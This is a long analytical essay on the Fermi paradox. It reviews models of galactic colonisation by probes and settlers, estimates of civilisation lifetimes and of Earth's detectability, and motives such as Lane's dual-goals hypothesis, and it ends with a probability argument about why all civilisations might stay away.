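The estimates range from 100 to 100 billion probes. Wiley calls this absurd and takes it to show how hard the Fermi paradox is to explain for anyone who thinks civilisations are common. It is hard to explain for anyone who also thinks those civilisations launch many probes, but even the lowest estimate assumes 100,000 societies and 10,000 launches, and nobody has evidence for either figure.

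The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman answered Tipler in 1983. As Wiley recounts their argument, a prudent civilisation would never build such machines, because a copying error could produce a strain that ignored its limits. It might turn on its makers, or go on multiplying until it had converted all the matter in the Galaxy into probes. Tipler had already conceded the danger and proposed designing the machines so that a faulty copy would never work.

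Wiley defends that safeguard by comparing probes to human cells. Filling the Galaxy takes about 10¹¹ copies, while the cells of a human body divide about 10¹⁶ times in a lifetime, and many people never develop cancer. Wiley argues that engineers should do better than evolution, which had no foresight. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the body also destroys many of its faulty cells, and nothing would do this for probes light-years apart. Wiley's other example, computer memory, is more convincing. Ordinary memory chips refresh every stored bit many times a second with almost no errors.

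A bigger problem with Sagan and Newman's reply is that the danger of the machines can explain their absence only if no civilisation has ever taken the risk of building them. One careless builder would be enough to fill the Galaxy with them, and the more dangerous they were, the harder they would be to overlook. A strain that consumed everything it reached would have consumed the asteroids long ago.

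Sagan also thought that an advanced civilisation would stop intelligent machines from spreading. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Tipler replied that we are intelligent machines ourselves, made of organic molecules, so one made of metal would also be a person. That argument might persuade some civilisations to let their machines spread, but it is little help in estimating how many would.

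Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that some mutant probes might evolve into predators that live off the others and stall the expansion. Wiley answers that predators which have to stop and reproduce cannot overtake prey moving away at full speed. The predators could still shield the region beyond where they first appeared, and enough separate outbreaks could enclose a civilisation's probes completely. But other civilisations would send probes from other directions, so the shielded regions would have to overlap everywhere to stop them all.

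Both sides are guessing about societies that nobody has observed. During the controversy over Tipler's argument, a reader wrote to Physics Today comparing our position to Aristotle's in physics. The available evidence comes from *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence*, a 2019 conference abstract, which reports that humans are already developing 3D printers meant to build whole robots from extraterrestrial material. Such printers make self-replicating probes more believable, but they are still a long way from a machine that can build a starship.

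### Population growth and slow fronts

In the 1970s Eric Jones simulated settlers spreading from star to star. As Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues describe it, population growth drove the expansion, and only worlds with large populations sent out ships. The edge of the settled region advanced at 6 per cent of the ships' speed. At that rate, settlers with ships travelling at 0.1c would take about 11 million years to cover Hart's 65,000 light-years. Jones concluded that no interstellar civilisation had yet arisen.

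Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, also started from population and reached the opposite conclusion. They borrowed equations that ecologists use for spreading animals (their example was the muskrat, which spread across Europe after people introduced it in 1905). In these equations

front speed ≈ 0.7 × √(D × γ)

where γ is the yearly rate of population growth and D measures how readily individuals move. D equals ψ × x² / 6, where ψ is the fraction of the population that emigrates each year and x is the distance to the next habitable world.

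Newman and Sagan set γ, the population growth rate, at 0.01 per cent a year, reasoning that any society that lasts long enough to settle other stars must have learned to control its numbers. They set ψ, the emigration rate, at one person in a hundred million a year, roughly what Earth would achieve by launching a space city of 10,000 people every century. With worlds about ten light-years apart, the front advances at about one kilometre a second and would need some 20 billion years to cross Hart's 65,000 light-years. They calculated that even the nearest civilisation, perhaps 200 light-years away, would have to keep expanding for 30 million years to reach us, or 13 billion years with no population growth.

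They stressed that the result depends only weakly on their choices, since the speed varies with the square root of each rate. This is true, but the plausible range for the rates is enormous. By their own estimate, Europeans emigrated to North America in the eighteenth century at 30,000 times the rate they assumed for starships. At that rate, their formula gives a front that moves about 170 times faster and crosses in about 110 million years. Newman and Sagan considered such a rate prohibitive between the stars, and they were probably right for ships full of people.

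According to Newman and Sagan, the two models differ in who sends out colonists. In Jones's model every full world goes on sending them, while in their own almost all colonists come from a thin layer at the edge, because the crowded worlds in the interior have nothing to spare. Both models assume that population is the motive, which is doubtful. Newman and Sagan cite a calculation by von Hoerner that a population growing by 2 per cent a year would fill every habitable planet within about 160 light-years in 500 years, even if its ships travelled at the speed of light. Emigration can't relieve overcrowding on that scale, so a civilisation that understood this would need some other reason to go. Curiosity, or a wish to survive the death of its star, would set a pace unrelated to the birth rate, and a self-replicating probe has no birth rate in this sense.

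Newman and Sagan also relied on expansion ending. They thought civilisations more than a million years old were unlikely to keep founding colonies. According to Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, the version published in 1981 concluded that we should not expect anyone to have settled Earth if the colonising phase lasts less than 3 million years. Hart's objection applies here too, since a single civilisation with a longer phase would be an exception. Newman and Sagan also assumed that few nearby stars with habitable planets are much older than the Sun. If the average rocky planet is about 7 billion years old, as Crawford says, that assumption is wrong.

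A slow colonisation front is a poor explanation for the absence of visitors who don't intend to stay. Newman and Sagan accepted that the nearest colony might be a few dozen light-years away, and that a ship travelling at 0.1c could get here in centuries. They thought nobody had made the trip because nobody had yet had a reason to.

### Colonies that lose interest

Hart was sure that no one could miss the Sun by accident, because if the residents of one neighbouring system ignored us, an expedition from another would arrive within a few thousand years. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, showed how civilisations could miss a whole region without deciding to avoid it.

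Landis assumed that ships have a maximum range and that each colony soon develops its own culture, because messages between stars take years. Each new culture sends out ships with probability P and otherwise stays at home. Physicists call this a percolation problem, after the way a liquid seeps through a porous material. Below a critical value of P, every expansion ends up enclosed by colonies that send out no ships. Well above it, colonisation fills the Galaxy and leaves only small voids. Near it, both the filled and the empty regions can be of any size.

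Landis took P as one third and gave each star about five neighbours within range. This is close to the critical value, which is 0.31 for a cubic grid with six neighbours per star, so the result is very sensitive to P. The smallest void is a single star whose six neighbours all send out no colonies. This has a probability of (1 − P)⁶, which is 9 per cent when P is one third, 1.6 per cent when P is one half, and 0.006 per cent when P is 0.8. Larger voids become rare even faster as P rises. Landis's explanation therefore works well if most colonies stop expanding and badly if most continue, and we have no observed colonies from which to estimate P.

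The more basic weakness of Landis's model is that a colony's first choice about whether to expand is final. Wiley repeated the simulation with P at one third, and the expansion stopped, as Landis had said it would. When he let colonies die, each death in the enclosing shell opened a gap through which the expansion continued. The same happened when he gave each colony a small probability of changing its choice at every step. As long as some colonies survive, every star is eventually visited. A void can therefore last only if the colonies around it survive and keep refusing to expand, through every change of government, fashion and religion, for as long as the Galaxy has had travellers.

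Other models also leave gaps. *Computer simulation of cultural drift* (1984) lets colonies' cultures change at random and produces irregular territories with unsettled habitable worlds close to the home planet. Galera, Galanti and Kinouchi (2018), in *Invasion percolation solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects*, propose a settlement front that grows slowly around large voids, and suggest that looking for civilisations near the Sun may be a mistake if we live in one of those voids. According to Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, nearly all the earlier models treated the stars as fixed points. Stars move, so this matters a great deal when the gaps are supposed to last for millions of years.

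### Stars that carry their settlers

Stars near the Sun drift past one another at about 30 kilometres a second, or one light-year every 10,000 years. A colony with no target in range can therefore wait for one to pass. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues included this drift in a model with a ship range, a ship speed, a pause between launches and a fraction f of star systems that settlers can use. They call a small f the "Aurora effect", after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which a planet that looks habitable turns out to be impossible to settle.

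If the stars stood still, a settlement front would need nearly four usable systems within range of each colony to be sure of continuing to spread. With a range of ten light-years, about 38 per cent of all systems would have to be usable. With fewer, the front would probably stall.

When the stars move, the settlement front doesn't stall. If only 3 per cent of systems are usable and ships still have a range of ten light-years, a new target comes within range about every 460,000 years. If usable systems are so rare that ships hardly matter, the colonies move with their stars, and the fastest stars lead the front at about 100 kilometres a second. At that speed it covers 100,000 light-years in 300 million years, which is an upper limit on the crossing time whatever the ships' range and speed and however rare the usable systems.

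A front of settlement can cross the Galaxy and leave many systems empty behind it. But filling 100 billion systems from a single one takes only about 37 doublings, and ten billion years is enough time even if each doubling takes 270 million years. Filling the Galaxy would take longer only if usable systems were so rare, or ships so limited in range, that a colony almost never came within reach of a target. If every system were usable, the ships' range would have to be less than 0.07 light-years.

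These are rough estimates, scaled up to the whole Galaxy from simulations of 10,000 usable systems in boxes a few hundred light-years across. The simulations left out the Galaxy's rotation, which the researchers expect would speed up the mixing. In a later simulation, described by Centauri Dreams, the rotation draws the settled region out into a spiral. Settlement still spreads quickly, even though each settlement launches at most one ship every 100,000 years, with a range of about ten light-years.

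The 300-million-year limit also assumes that settled systems stay settled. A colony that waits 460,000 years for a passing star must survive that long. In the later simulation, technology lasts 100 million years in each settlement, but the outcome can be quite different if settlements die sooner.

### Settlements that die

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues therefore asked what a galaxy looks like long after the front has passed, if colonies keep dying and others keep replacing them. Two times control the answer. Tl is the average time between a settlement's launches towards usable systems, and Ts is how long a settlement lasts. A settlement dies, in their sense, when it permanently stops sending ships, for whatever reason. If X is the fraction of usable systems with a living settlement, then

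rate of change of X = X(1 − X)/Tl − X/Ts

The first term counts new settlements. Each existing one launches every Tl years, and a launch succeeds only if its target is empty, which has probability 1 − X. The second term counts deaths. The two balance when

X = 1 − Tl/Ts

If settlements die out before they can launch (Ts < Tl), X falls to zero. In a balanced galaxy, each settlement founds one successor on average.

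A given empty system receives settlers at an average rate of X/Tl. If arrivals are independent of one another, the chance that nobody comes for a time T is

P = e^(−TX/Tl)

Suppose settlements launch every 0.5 million years and last 1 million years. Then X is 0.5, so half of the usable systems are occupied at any time, and an empty one receives an average of one arrival every million years. The chance of no arrivals in a million years is e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. For ten million years it is e⁻¹⁰, about 0.005 per cent.

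In one example from Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 3 per cent of systems are usable and settlements last a million years, which gives about a 10 per cent chance that Earth has had no settlers for at least a million years. In one of their simulations, settlements lasted 125,000 years but needed about 210,000 years to find a target, so by the formula every settlement should have died out. Instead, a few clusters of tens of systems survived, because their usable stars happened to be close enough together for neighbours to resettle each other when a settlement died out. Outside the clusters, the chance of a million years without settlers was about 89 per cent.

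The paper bases its million-year window on the length of its simulations, not on an estimate of how long traces of a settlement would last. It notes that a longer window makes intermediate probabilities smaller for short-lived settlements, at least in its formula. If the 89 per cent applied independently to each million years, the probability would be 31 per cent over ten million years and about 1 in 100,000 over a hundred million. The decline may be slower, because clusters and voids can persist.

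So how could a settled galaxy leave a usable system alone for much longer? The formula allows two ways.

| Time between launches (Tl) | Settlement lifetime (Ts) | Systems settled | Alone for 1 million years | 10 million years | 100 million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 million years | 1 million years | 50% | 37% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 0.5 million years | 0.5025 million years | 0.5% | 99% | 91% | 37% |
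| 100 million years | 200 million years | 50% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

The first way is for settlement lifetimes to match launch times almost exactly, to within half a per cent in the table's second case. If settlements lasted slightly less long, they would all die out, and if they lasted twice as long, someone would have reached Earth. The model includes no mechanism that would make the two times match. The second way is for both times to be very long. With a ten-light-year range, waiting 100 million years for a target means that only about one star in 7,000 has a usable system, which is quite possible if settlers need a planet much like their own. But settlements would also have to last 200 million years, which is harder to believe.

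*Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox*, a Nautilus article by one of the paper's authors, explains that the question is whether anyone has settled the Solar System recently, not whether anyone has ever visited it. On that question, the paper weakens Hart's conclusion, because he treated an empty Earth as proof of an empty Galaxy. It weakens Tipler's argument much less. Almost every system is usable for a machine that can work with asteroids, so with a ten-light-year range it always has about ten targets within reach and doesn't have to wait for the stars to move. If such machines launched every thousand years and lasted far longer than that, the formula would give us no realistic chance of being left alone for a million years, so the absence of self-replicating probes would need another explanation.

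### How long do civilisations last?

The steady-state model needs a lifetime for settlements, and nobody has one. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, turn the problem round and use the Fermi paradox to estimate how long civilisations can last. They start from a version of the Drake equation:

N = (habitable planets) × f × L / (5 billion years)

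Here f is the fraction of habitable planets that produce a technological civilisation, L is how long that civilisation lasts, and 5 billion years is how long a planet like Earth can support life. They assume a million habitable planets and set f to 1. If we are the only civilisation alive now, N is no more than 1, so L is at most 5,000 years.

They present this as an upper limit under optimistic assumptions, and it depends heavily on those assumptions. Their estimate of the number of habitable planets runs from about 10,000 to over 7 million, which alone moves the limit from 500,000 years to under 700. Setting f to 1 assumes that every habitable planet eventually produces a technological species. They defend this by arguing that evolution tends towards complexity, but on Earth it took about 4 billion years and produced only one such species. If one planet in a hundred succeeds, the limit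 rises to 500,000 years.

The requirement that N be no more than 1 is the weakest part. The absence of visitors doesn't show that nobody else is alive, as Rahvar and Rouhani acknowledge when they discuss distance. If two civilisations exist at once, they are typically about 20,000 light-years apart, a journey of about 200,000 years at 0.1c. Civilisations that lasted 50,000 years could therefore overlap without meeting. Rahvar and Rouhani accept on this basis that any lifetime between 5,000 and about 100,000 years fits what we observe.

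Their figure of 200,000 years assumes two civilisations. With f at 1, however, their equation gives 40 civilisations for a lifetime that long, so the nearest would be much closer. Solving both equations together gives a lifetime of about 77,000 years, with 15 civilisations alive at a time. A civilisation that lasted this long could just reach its nearest neighbour before dying out. This lifetime is 15 times the limit in their abstract.

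Even the 77,000-year figure limits only visits by civilisations that still exist when their ships arrive. Wiley notes that a self-replicating probe can outlast the society that built it. On Rahvar and Rouhani's optimistic assumptions, a new civilisation appears somewhere in the Galaxy every 5,000 years, which makes a million in 5 billion years. If any of them had launched such a probe early enough, it or its copies could have reached Earth even if the civilisation died out soon after the launch.

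## Who would know about Earth, and why would they come?

Self-replicating probes that spread to every star would reach Earth even if their makers didn't know it existed. Any other visitor would need a reason to choose the Sun from 100 billion stars, and whether it had one would depend on what Earth looks like from a distance.

### What Earth looks like from far away

Earth's air has contained oxygen for about 2 billion years. Oxygen is a biosignature because it reacts with rocks and volcanic gases and would vanish if living things stopped making it. Light carrying this evidence has long since passed every star in the Galaxy. Our radio signals are much younger. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (Wandel, 2022) dates the first broadcasts that could escape into space to the 1930s.

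Earth's oxygen may be hard to detect. Spahn and Teufl think that observers could detect Earth's biosignature only from some directions, and probably only from within tens of light-years. They have in mind methods like ours, which often rely on a planet crossing the face of its star, and Earth does that as viewed from only about one star in 200. But astronomers are already planning telescopes that separate a planet's light from its star's, which works from any direction.

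Our technology is harder to detect from a distance than the oxygen in our atmosphere. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away each of our technosignatures could be detected with only the instruments that we have or are planning.

| Technosignature | Greatest distance (light-years) |
| --- | --- |
| City lights | 0.036 |
| A transmitter like Voyager's | 0.97 |
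| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution (at its 1980 peak) | 5.7 |
| NASA's Deep Space Network, which sends commands to spacecraft | 65 |
| Planetary radar, which bounces signals off planets and asteroids | 12,000 |

Signals from the last two systems have not yet travelled these distances, since neither system has been transmitting for as many years as its range in light-years. Their beams are also very narrow. *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* (2025) gives a beam width of 0.13 degrees for the network's largest dishes at their lower frequency, so each beam covers about one three-millionth of the sky. The paper also gives a shorter range of about 23 light-years for a half-hour observation.

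The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, slightly too far for a civilisation there with our equipment to detect our phone networks. Range grows with the square root of sensitivity, so a receiver 40 times as sensitive would detect them from 25 light-years. An older civilisation could presumably build one. Its detection range would then be limited by how long our signals have been travelling.

Osmanov (2023), in *Are we visible to advanced alien civilizations?*, considers observers who could see individual buildings on Earth. Telescopes spread over ten times the distance between the Earth and the Sun could resolve a ten-metre structure from about 3,000 light-years. Observers that far away would see Earth as it was around 1000 BC, so they might find the pyramids but no satellites.

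### Who could have responded by now

Suppose someone noticed a signal that left Earth in 1950 and set off at once. The signal takes d years to cover d light-years, and a ship travelling at a fraction β of the speed of light takes d/β years to come back. Both journeys must fit into the 76 years since 1950, so

d = 76 / (1 + 1/β)

At 0.1c this gives about 7 light-years, which takes in only three star systems: Alpha Centauri, Barnard's Star and Luhman 16, a pair of brown dwarfs (objects too small to shine as ordinary stars do). At 0.5c the limit is about 25 light-years, which takes in roughly 150 stars. The same formula works for older signs of life. Sheikh and colleagues mention that farming may have changed the atmosphere detectably from 6,000 or 7,000 years ago, although researchers still debate this.

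| What the visitor noticed | Limit at 0.01c | At 0.1c | At 0.5c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radio from 1950 | 0.8 light-years | 7 | 25 |
| Farming from 6,000 years ago | 59 light-years | 545 | 2,000 |
| Oxygen from 2 billion years ago | The whole Galaxy | The whole Galaxy | The whole Galaxy |

Wandel rounds the time since the first broadcasts to 100 years, which raises the limit at 0.1c to 9 light-years. If the Galaxy contains 10,000 civilisations, his formula gives a chance of about 1 in 12,000 that one of them is that close. This is too high, because the formula treats the Galaxy as a flat sheet. Ten thousand civilisations among 100 billion stars is one for every ten million stars, and only about ten stars lie within 9 light-years, so the chance is nearer one in a million.

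The odds of a reply or a visit improve as our radio signals reach more stars. Wandel defines the "Contact Era" as the time when a reply or a probe becomes likely. For 10,000 civilisations and probes travelling at 0.1c, it begins about 11,000 years after a planet's first broadcasts. If visitors come only in response to radio, it is no surprise that none have arrived.

### Would oxygen be enough?

Wandel's explanation works only if oxygen, as a sign of life on Earth, would not be reason enough to visit. He argues that living planets are probably common, so a civilisation with limited resources would not send a probe to each one, just as we don't plan to land a spacecraft on every asteroid.

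Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, argues the opposite. He estimates that about 2 million old, single, Sun-like stars have come within 100 light-years of us since oxygen built up in Earth's atmosphere. (His stated inputs give 3.6 million, which makes little difference.) He argues that a civilisation at any of them would surely have had large space telescopes and seen a living world with oceans and continents. It might have signalled for thousands of years, but nobody on Earth could have answered. It would then have had to give up or send a spacecraft, and Zuckerman thinks it would have sent one. At 1% of the speed of light, a 100-light-year trip would have taken 10,000 years.

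He therefore takes the absence of probes as evidence that none of those 2 million stars had a curious, communicative civilisation. Those stars are one in 10,000 of the Galaxy's roughly 20 billion similar stars, so he estimates that the Galaxy has fewer than about 10,000 such civilisations.

That limit is not firm. If there were exactly 10,000 civilisations, we should expect one on average to have passed by, but there would still be a 37 per cent chance that none had. That chance would fall to 5 per cent only if there were about 30,000. If only one civilisation in ten would send a probe that we could still find, the limit rises tenfold again.

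Wandel and Zuckerman disagree mainly about how special Earth looks. Wandel's formula, with his standard values, puts about 4,000 living planets within 100 light-years of any civilisation. Zuckerman counts only old, single, Sun-like stars, and assumes that 30 per cent have a planet in the right place, a tenth of those planets are alive, and a tenth of the living ones have both land and sea. That leaves 600 worlds like Earth within 650 light-years, or about two within 100 light-years. A civilisation with 4,000 candidates might well skip Earth, but would be much less likely to if it had only two. Both writers had to guess how often life begins, so nobody can yet say which situation a passing civilisation would have faced.

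### What a telescope can't do

A civilisation that can study Earth from home might have no need to come, but how much it could learn depends on its telescopes. In *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets*, Turyshev (2025) found that no conventional telescope, or group of them working together, could map an Earth-sized planet from 33 light-years away in a grid of ten pixels by ten, each about 1,300 kilometres wide. None could both resolve enough detail and collect enough light.

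The one method that passed his test uses the Sun as a lens. The Sun's gravity bends passing light to a focus that begins 550 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and brightens the image about ten billion times. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-like Exoplanets with the Solar Gravitational Lens* (2026) tests the idea numerically with a real picture of Earth, adding errors from changing clouds and imperfect navigation. Other civilisations could do the same with their own stars, but each spacecraft would have to stay directly on the far side of the star from its target, so it could study only one planetary system.

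Osmanov calculates that his observers would need telescopes about 3 million kilometres across, twice the width of the Sun, to collect enough light. Even a mirror weighing one gram per square metre would have a mass of 7 trillion tonnes at that size. By contrast, the kinetic energy of Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe at 0.01c is less than three seconds of humanity's energy use. Sending a probe to see fine detail therefore seems to take far fewer resources than observing from home. It is also far slower, since a probe from 3,000 light-years away would take 300,000 years to arrive.

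No telescope could reveal genomes, fossils or most of what people write. Crawford similarly argues that if our own searches find rich biospheres with no sign of technology, we may eventually have to send probes to learn whether civilisations are hiding there. A civilisation could therefore learn from remote observation whether Earth has life, but not how that life works.

### One civilisation's decision

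Whether to send a probe is a question of expected value. A simple way to write it is that the trip is worth making if

p × V × e^(−rT) > C + q × H

Here p is the chance that the probe arrives and works, V is the value of what it would achieve, and T is the number of years until the results get home. The discount rate r is how much less the sender values a benefit for each year of delay. C is the cost, q is the chance that the probe causes a disaster for its makers, and H is how bad that disaster would be.

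The delay can matter more than the energy. For a planet 100 light-years away and a probe travelling at 0.01c, the delay is 10,100 years, including the century the report takes to travel home. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, which is low by human standards, the benefit shrinks by a factor of about 10⁴⁴, and no trip is worth making. At 0.01 per cent a year, the benefit keeps over a third of its value.

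Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, mention an economic argument that every civilisation will be too impatient to settle other stars, but it is hard to see why that should be true of all of them. Zuckerman points out that to a society that lives for a billion years, 10,000 years is like a third of a day in a human life. But a society that expects to last only a few thousand years would have no reason to wait that long.

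The value V depends on the motive, and the cost of transport rules out some of the motives people usually suggest.

Materials are the easiest motive to rule out. Bringing one kilogram home at 0.01c takes at least 1.25 million kilowatt-hours, not counting the energy needed to accelerate the fuel or to brake. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 15 kilowatt-hours. The elements on Earth also exist around other stars, and an advanced civilisation could make almost anything from local ingredients if it knew how. *The extraterrestrial hypothesis* (Lane, 2025) concludes for this reason that trade in goods between the stars would never be profitable.

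Emigration can't relieve crowding for those who stay behind, but living space could still attract those who leave. Wright and colleagues point out that small groups of Europeans first settled the Americas and Australia for a variety of social and political reasons once ships could get them there, not because Europe had run out of room. A group like that might want a planet of its own, but it would have no reason to choose Earth unless it needed air and oceans like ours.

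A dying star is a better reason to leave, but few civilisations can have faced one yet. By the figures Spahn and Teufl use, 89 per cent of stars belong to types that last 25 billion years or more on average, far longer than the Galaxy has existed. But stars like the Sun overheat their planets well before they die, so some civilisations may already have had to move, though perhaps not far. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, cites an argument that surviving beside the remnant of the old star would be easier than leaving. Even a civilisation that did leave would need only one new home.

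Curiosity and safety are much more plausible motives given the difficulty of interstellar transport, because both require information, which can be sent home by radio or laser. The sender only has to get a small machine here.

### Lane's dual-goals hypothesis

Lane, a philosopher, built a theory of alien behaviour from these two motives and called it the dual-goals hypothesis. It has six steps:

1. However divided a civilisation is internally, it acts as a single agent towards outsiders.
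2. It is rational. Whatever else it wants, it therefore wants to survive and to acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal.
3. To survive, it has to know about possible rivals, and the most valuable resource that other inhabited planets can offer is information.
4. Telescopes can't supply enough information or remove a threat, so it sends out self-replicating probes, some of which stay near inhabited planets.
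5. The probes hide. If we knew about them, we might interfere, copy their technology or give away where they came from, and our culture would change and become less informative.
6. If a planet becomes more dangerous than its information is worth, the probes remove the threat, possibly by destroying its civilisation.

Such probes would have had ample time to cross the Galaxy, so on this view one could well be here now, and we are alive because we are still harmless to its makers. Lane thinks this gives visitors a stronger motive than the zoo hypothesis does, because they would come for safety as well as curiosity. He contrasts it with the dark forest hypothesis, in which civilisations hide or strike first, and argues that a determined killer would have destroyed life on Earth long ago.

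The idea that almost any goal makes survival and resources useful comes from work on artificial intelligence. It is plausible, but it implies only that a civilisation would want some safety and information. The hypothesis requires a civilisation to want enough of both to watch planets all over the Galaxy for millions of years.

Political scientists also question treating a society as a single agent. According to the review *SETI in 2022* (2024), Lindsey argued that the assumption of a "unified rational actor" is probably no better founded for aliens than for human states. Lane answers that we could not frame any useful theory without it, but its usefulness is not evidence that it is true. Sending probes hardly requires unity, since one faction could launch them, but hiding does, because every probe near every planet would have to keep quiet for millions of years, under orders that might take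 thousands of years to arrive. Wright and colleagues argue that no culture could stay united over such distances.

A concern for survival is also a reason not to send probes. Lane cites a calculation by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. By that reasoning, even tiny dangers justify enormous effort to avoid them. But probes bring dangers too. Self-replicating probes could produce a faulty strain, as Sagan and Newman warned, and an enemy might use a captured probe to find its makers. A civilisation could therefore just as reasonably stay at home and keep quiet. Lane accepts that civilisations which arise late might do this, for fear of attracting older ones.

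The value of information is uncertain too. Lane thinks an inhabited planet would keep producing new things to learn, and gives the example of Velcro, whose inventor got the idea from burrs stuck to his socks. On a planet without hooked seeds, perhaps nobody would think of it. He also expects advanced civilisations to be able to model the behaviour of simpler societies, and the better their models, the less they would gain by watching us.

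The evidence can't yet settle the matter. If the probes hide successfully, we should see nothing whether or not they have come, so our failure to find one doesn't favour either hypothesis. Lane counts the failure of searches for distant civilisations as a successful test, but an empty Galaxy would explain that as well. He does expect the probes to occasionally fail to stay hidden, so he thinks some reports of UAP deserve a closer look. The hypothesis does supply a coherent reason for a small, quiet visitor to come, and many people who dismiss the idea assume there can't be one.

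### Boredom and limits to growth

Corbet's picture of other civilisations is much duller. He proposes that technology levels off not far above ours and that the Galaxy holds a modest number of civilisations, perhaps 100,000. They can't build enormous structures and don't much want to. Once they have met enough others at the same level, another meeting isn't worth the wait or the risk that their own probes will attack them.

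Corbet's evidence that technology levels off is thin. He cites a study that found scientific papers and patents becoming less disruptive, and notes that Americans use less energy per person than they did in 1979. Both trends cover a few decades of one species' history. A plateau also does little to keep visitors away, because Corbet accepts that machines not much better than ours might reach the nearest stars. His explanation for the absence of visitors therefore depends mostly on boredom and fear.

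In his toy model, a civilisation stops exploring after it has met 100 others. If the Galaxy has 100,000 civilisations, each will have explored about 0.1 per cent of the disc by then. Expanding at 0.001c, a civilisation would take nearly 2 million years to do this and would reach about 1,800 light-years from home.

But 100,000 civilisations exploring 0.1 per cent each would cover the Galaxy 100 times over. Corbet expects neighbouring regions to overlap, so perhaps only the first explorer in each would send probes. Even then, about a thousand explored regions would cover the Galaxy, and one of them would contain the Sun. The model explains why no single civilisation explores everything, but not why none has come here. Corbet's best answer is that civilisations might notice one another's stray radio signals before they build any probes, and then not bother to build them. He admits that the weakest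 part of this argument may be that it needs either enough civilisations for them to lose interest in one another or a universal reluctance to send self-replicating probes. If civilisations are rare, he says, each new one would be very interesting to the others.

Haqq-Misra and Baum give a different reason for staying small. They think the Fermi paradox assumes that civilisations grow exponentially, as humanity recently has. They also think no civilisation can keep this up. On Easter Island, they write, the loss of resources probably caused or worsened a collapse in population. The !Kung San of the Kalahari are an intelligent people whose numbers did not grow exponentially. Other civilisations may have grown too slowly to reach us, or spread quickly and collapsed.

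They are right about exponential growth. Osmanov estimates that if our energy use rose by 1 per cent a year, we would be using the Sun's whole output in about 3,000 years. But a civilisation that stops growing can still travel. Wright and colleagues calculate that settlers could fill the Galaxy within about a billion years if each colony sent out one ship every 10,000 years, even if no colony's population grew. They compare this with the first human migrations out of Africa, when people spread by forming new tribes, whether or not each tribe lived sustainably.

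Haqq-Misra and Baum say that a slow-growing civilisation could explore with small, long-lived probes, and they recommend searching the Solar System for them. Their argument therefore explains fairly well why nobody has settled Earth, but it is a poor explanation for why no probe has come.

### What human exploration can tell us

Almost everyone in this debate appeals to human history. Zuckerman writes that everything we know about human nature suggests a technological species would send a spacecraft, since we studied the planets through telescopes and then sent probes as soon as we could. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) supports Haqq-Misra and Baum's criticism that such arguments are based on one species and on a mistaken view of its past as a steady series of colonial expansions.

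Human history shows that at least one technological species is curious enough to send machines to other worlds with no prospect of profit. Wright and colleagues observe that European culture before the fifteenth century had little interest in crossing the Atlantic, yet groups within it settled the Americas twice. This suggests that what most members of a civilisation want is a poor guide to what some of them will do. It is therefore harder to believe that every member of a civilisation would stay at home for a million years, although nobody knows whether other species are as varied as we are.

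But no human society has ever paid for something that would produce its first result only after 10,000 years, which is how long a probe travelling at 0.01c would take to reach a living planet 100 light-years away. Zuckerman's best example from our history is the exploration of the planets. Voyager 2 took 12 years to reach Neptune, the farthest of them, so the people who launched it could expect to see the pictures.

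## Could every civilisation have stayed away or stayed hidden?

Civilisations willing to wait 10,000 years for a result may well be rare, but if there have been many civilisations, a few patient ones would have been enough. Hart used this reasoning against every explanation based on motive, arguing that the motive must hold for every civilisation at every time. He imagined that in 600,000 BC the inhabitants of a planet of the star Vega cared only about spiritual contemplation. Their descendants in 599,000 BC or 598,000 BC might have been more interested in space travel. Even if Vega's inhabitants never changed, that would not explain why nobody came from Sirius or Altair.

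### How hard it is for everyone to agree

Suppose that N civilisations could reach Earth, and that each independently stays away with probability p. The chance that all stay away is p^N. If p is 0.99 and N is 1,000, this is about 0.00004, or 1 in 23,000. For an even chance that all 1,000 stay away, p would have to be 0.9993.

The same calculation applies to one civilisation over time. If the Vegans reconsidered every thousand years for a million years, with a 99 per cent chance of staying at home each time, the chance that they never left would also be 0.00004.

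Wright and colleagues call it the "monocultural fallacy" to take an explanation that might fit one culture of one species and apply it to every culture of every species. Their examples include species that ruin their climate, lose themselves in computer simulations or refuse to admit immature species to an interstellar club. They add that supposing only a few civilisations ever arose doesn't rescue such an explanation, because it concedes Hart's point that they are rare. This is fair, but "rare" can mean very different numbers. With 100 civilisations and the same p, the chance that all stay away is 37 per cent. A hundred in the whole history of the Galaxy is only one for every billion stars, but Hart concluded that we are probably alone.

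### Where the calculation can fail

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the civilisations' decisions are independent. A common cause is a single factor that acts on all of them at once. If there is a chance q that such a cause stops everyone, and otherwise they decide independently, then

chance that nobody comes = q + (1 − q) × p^N

The table uses p = 0.99 and q = 0.05.

| Civilisations able to come | Chance that nobody comes, if independent | With a 5 per cent chance of a common cause |
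| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 5% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 5% |

However many civilisations there are, the chance that they all stay away or hidden never falls below q. If we were alone, we would certainly see no visitors, so their absence can multiply the odds that we are alone by at most 1/q, or 20 here. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 4 that we are alone would end with odds of at most 20 to 4, or 83 per cent. Someone who remains sure that there are 1,000 civilisations, despite seeing no visitors, should be 99.9 per cent sure that a common cause is keeping them away or hidden.

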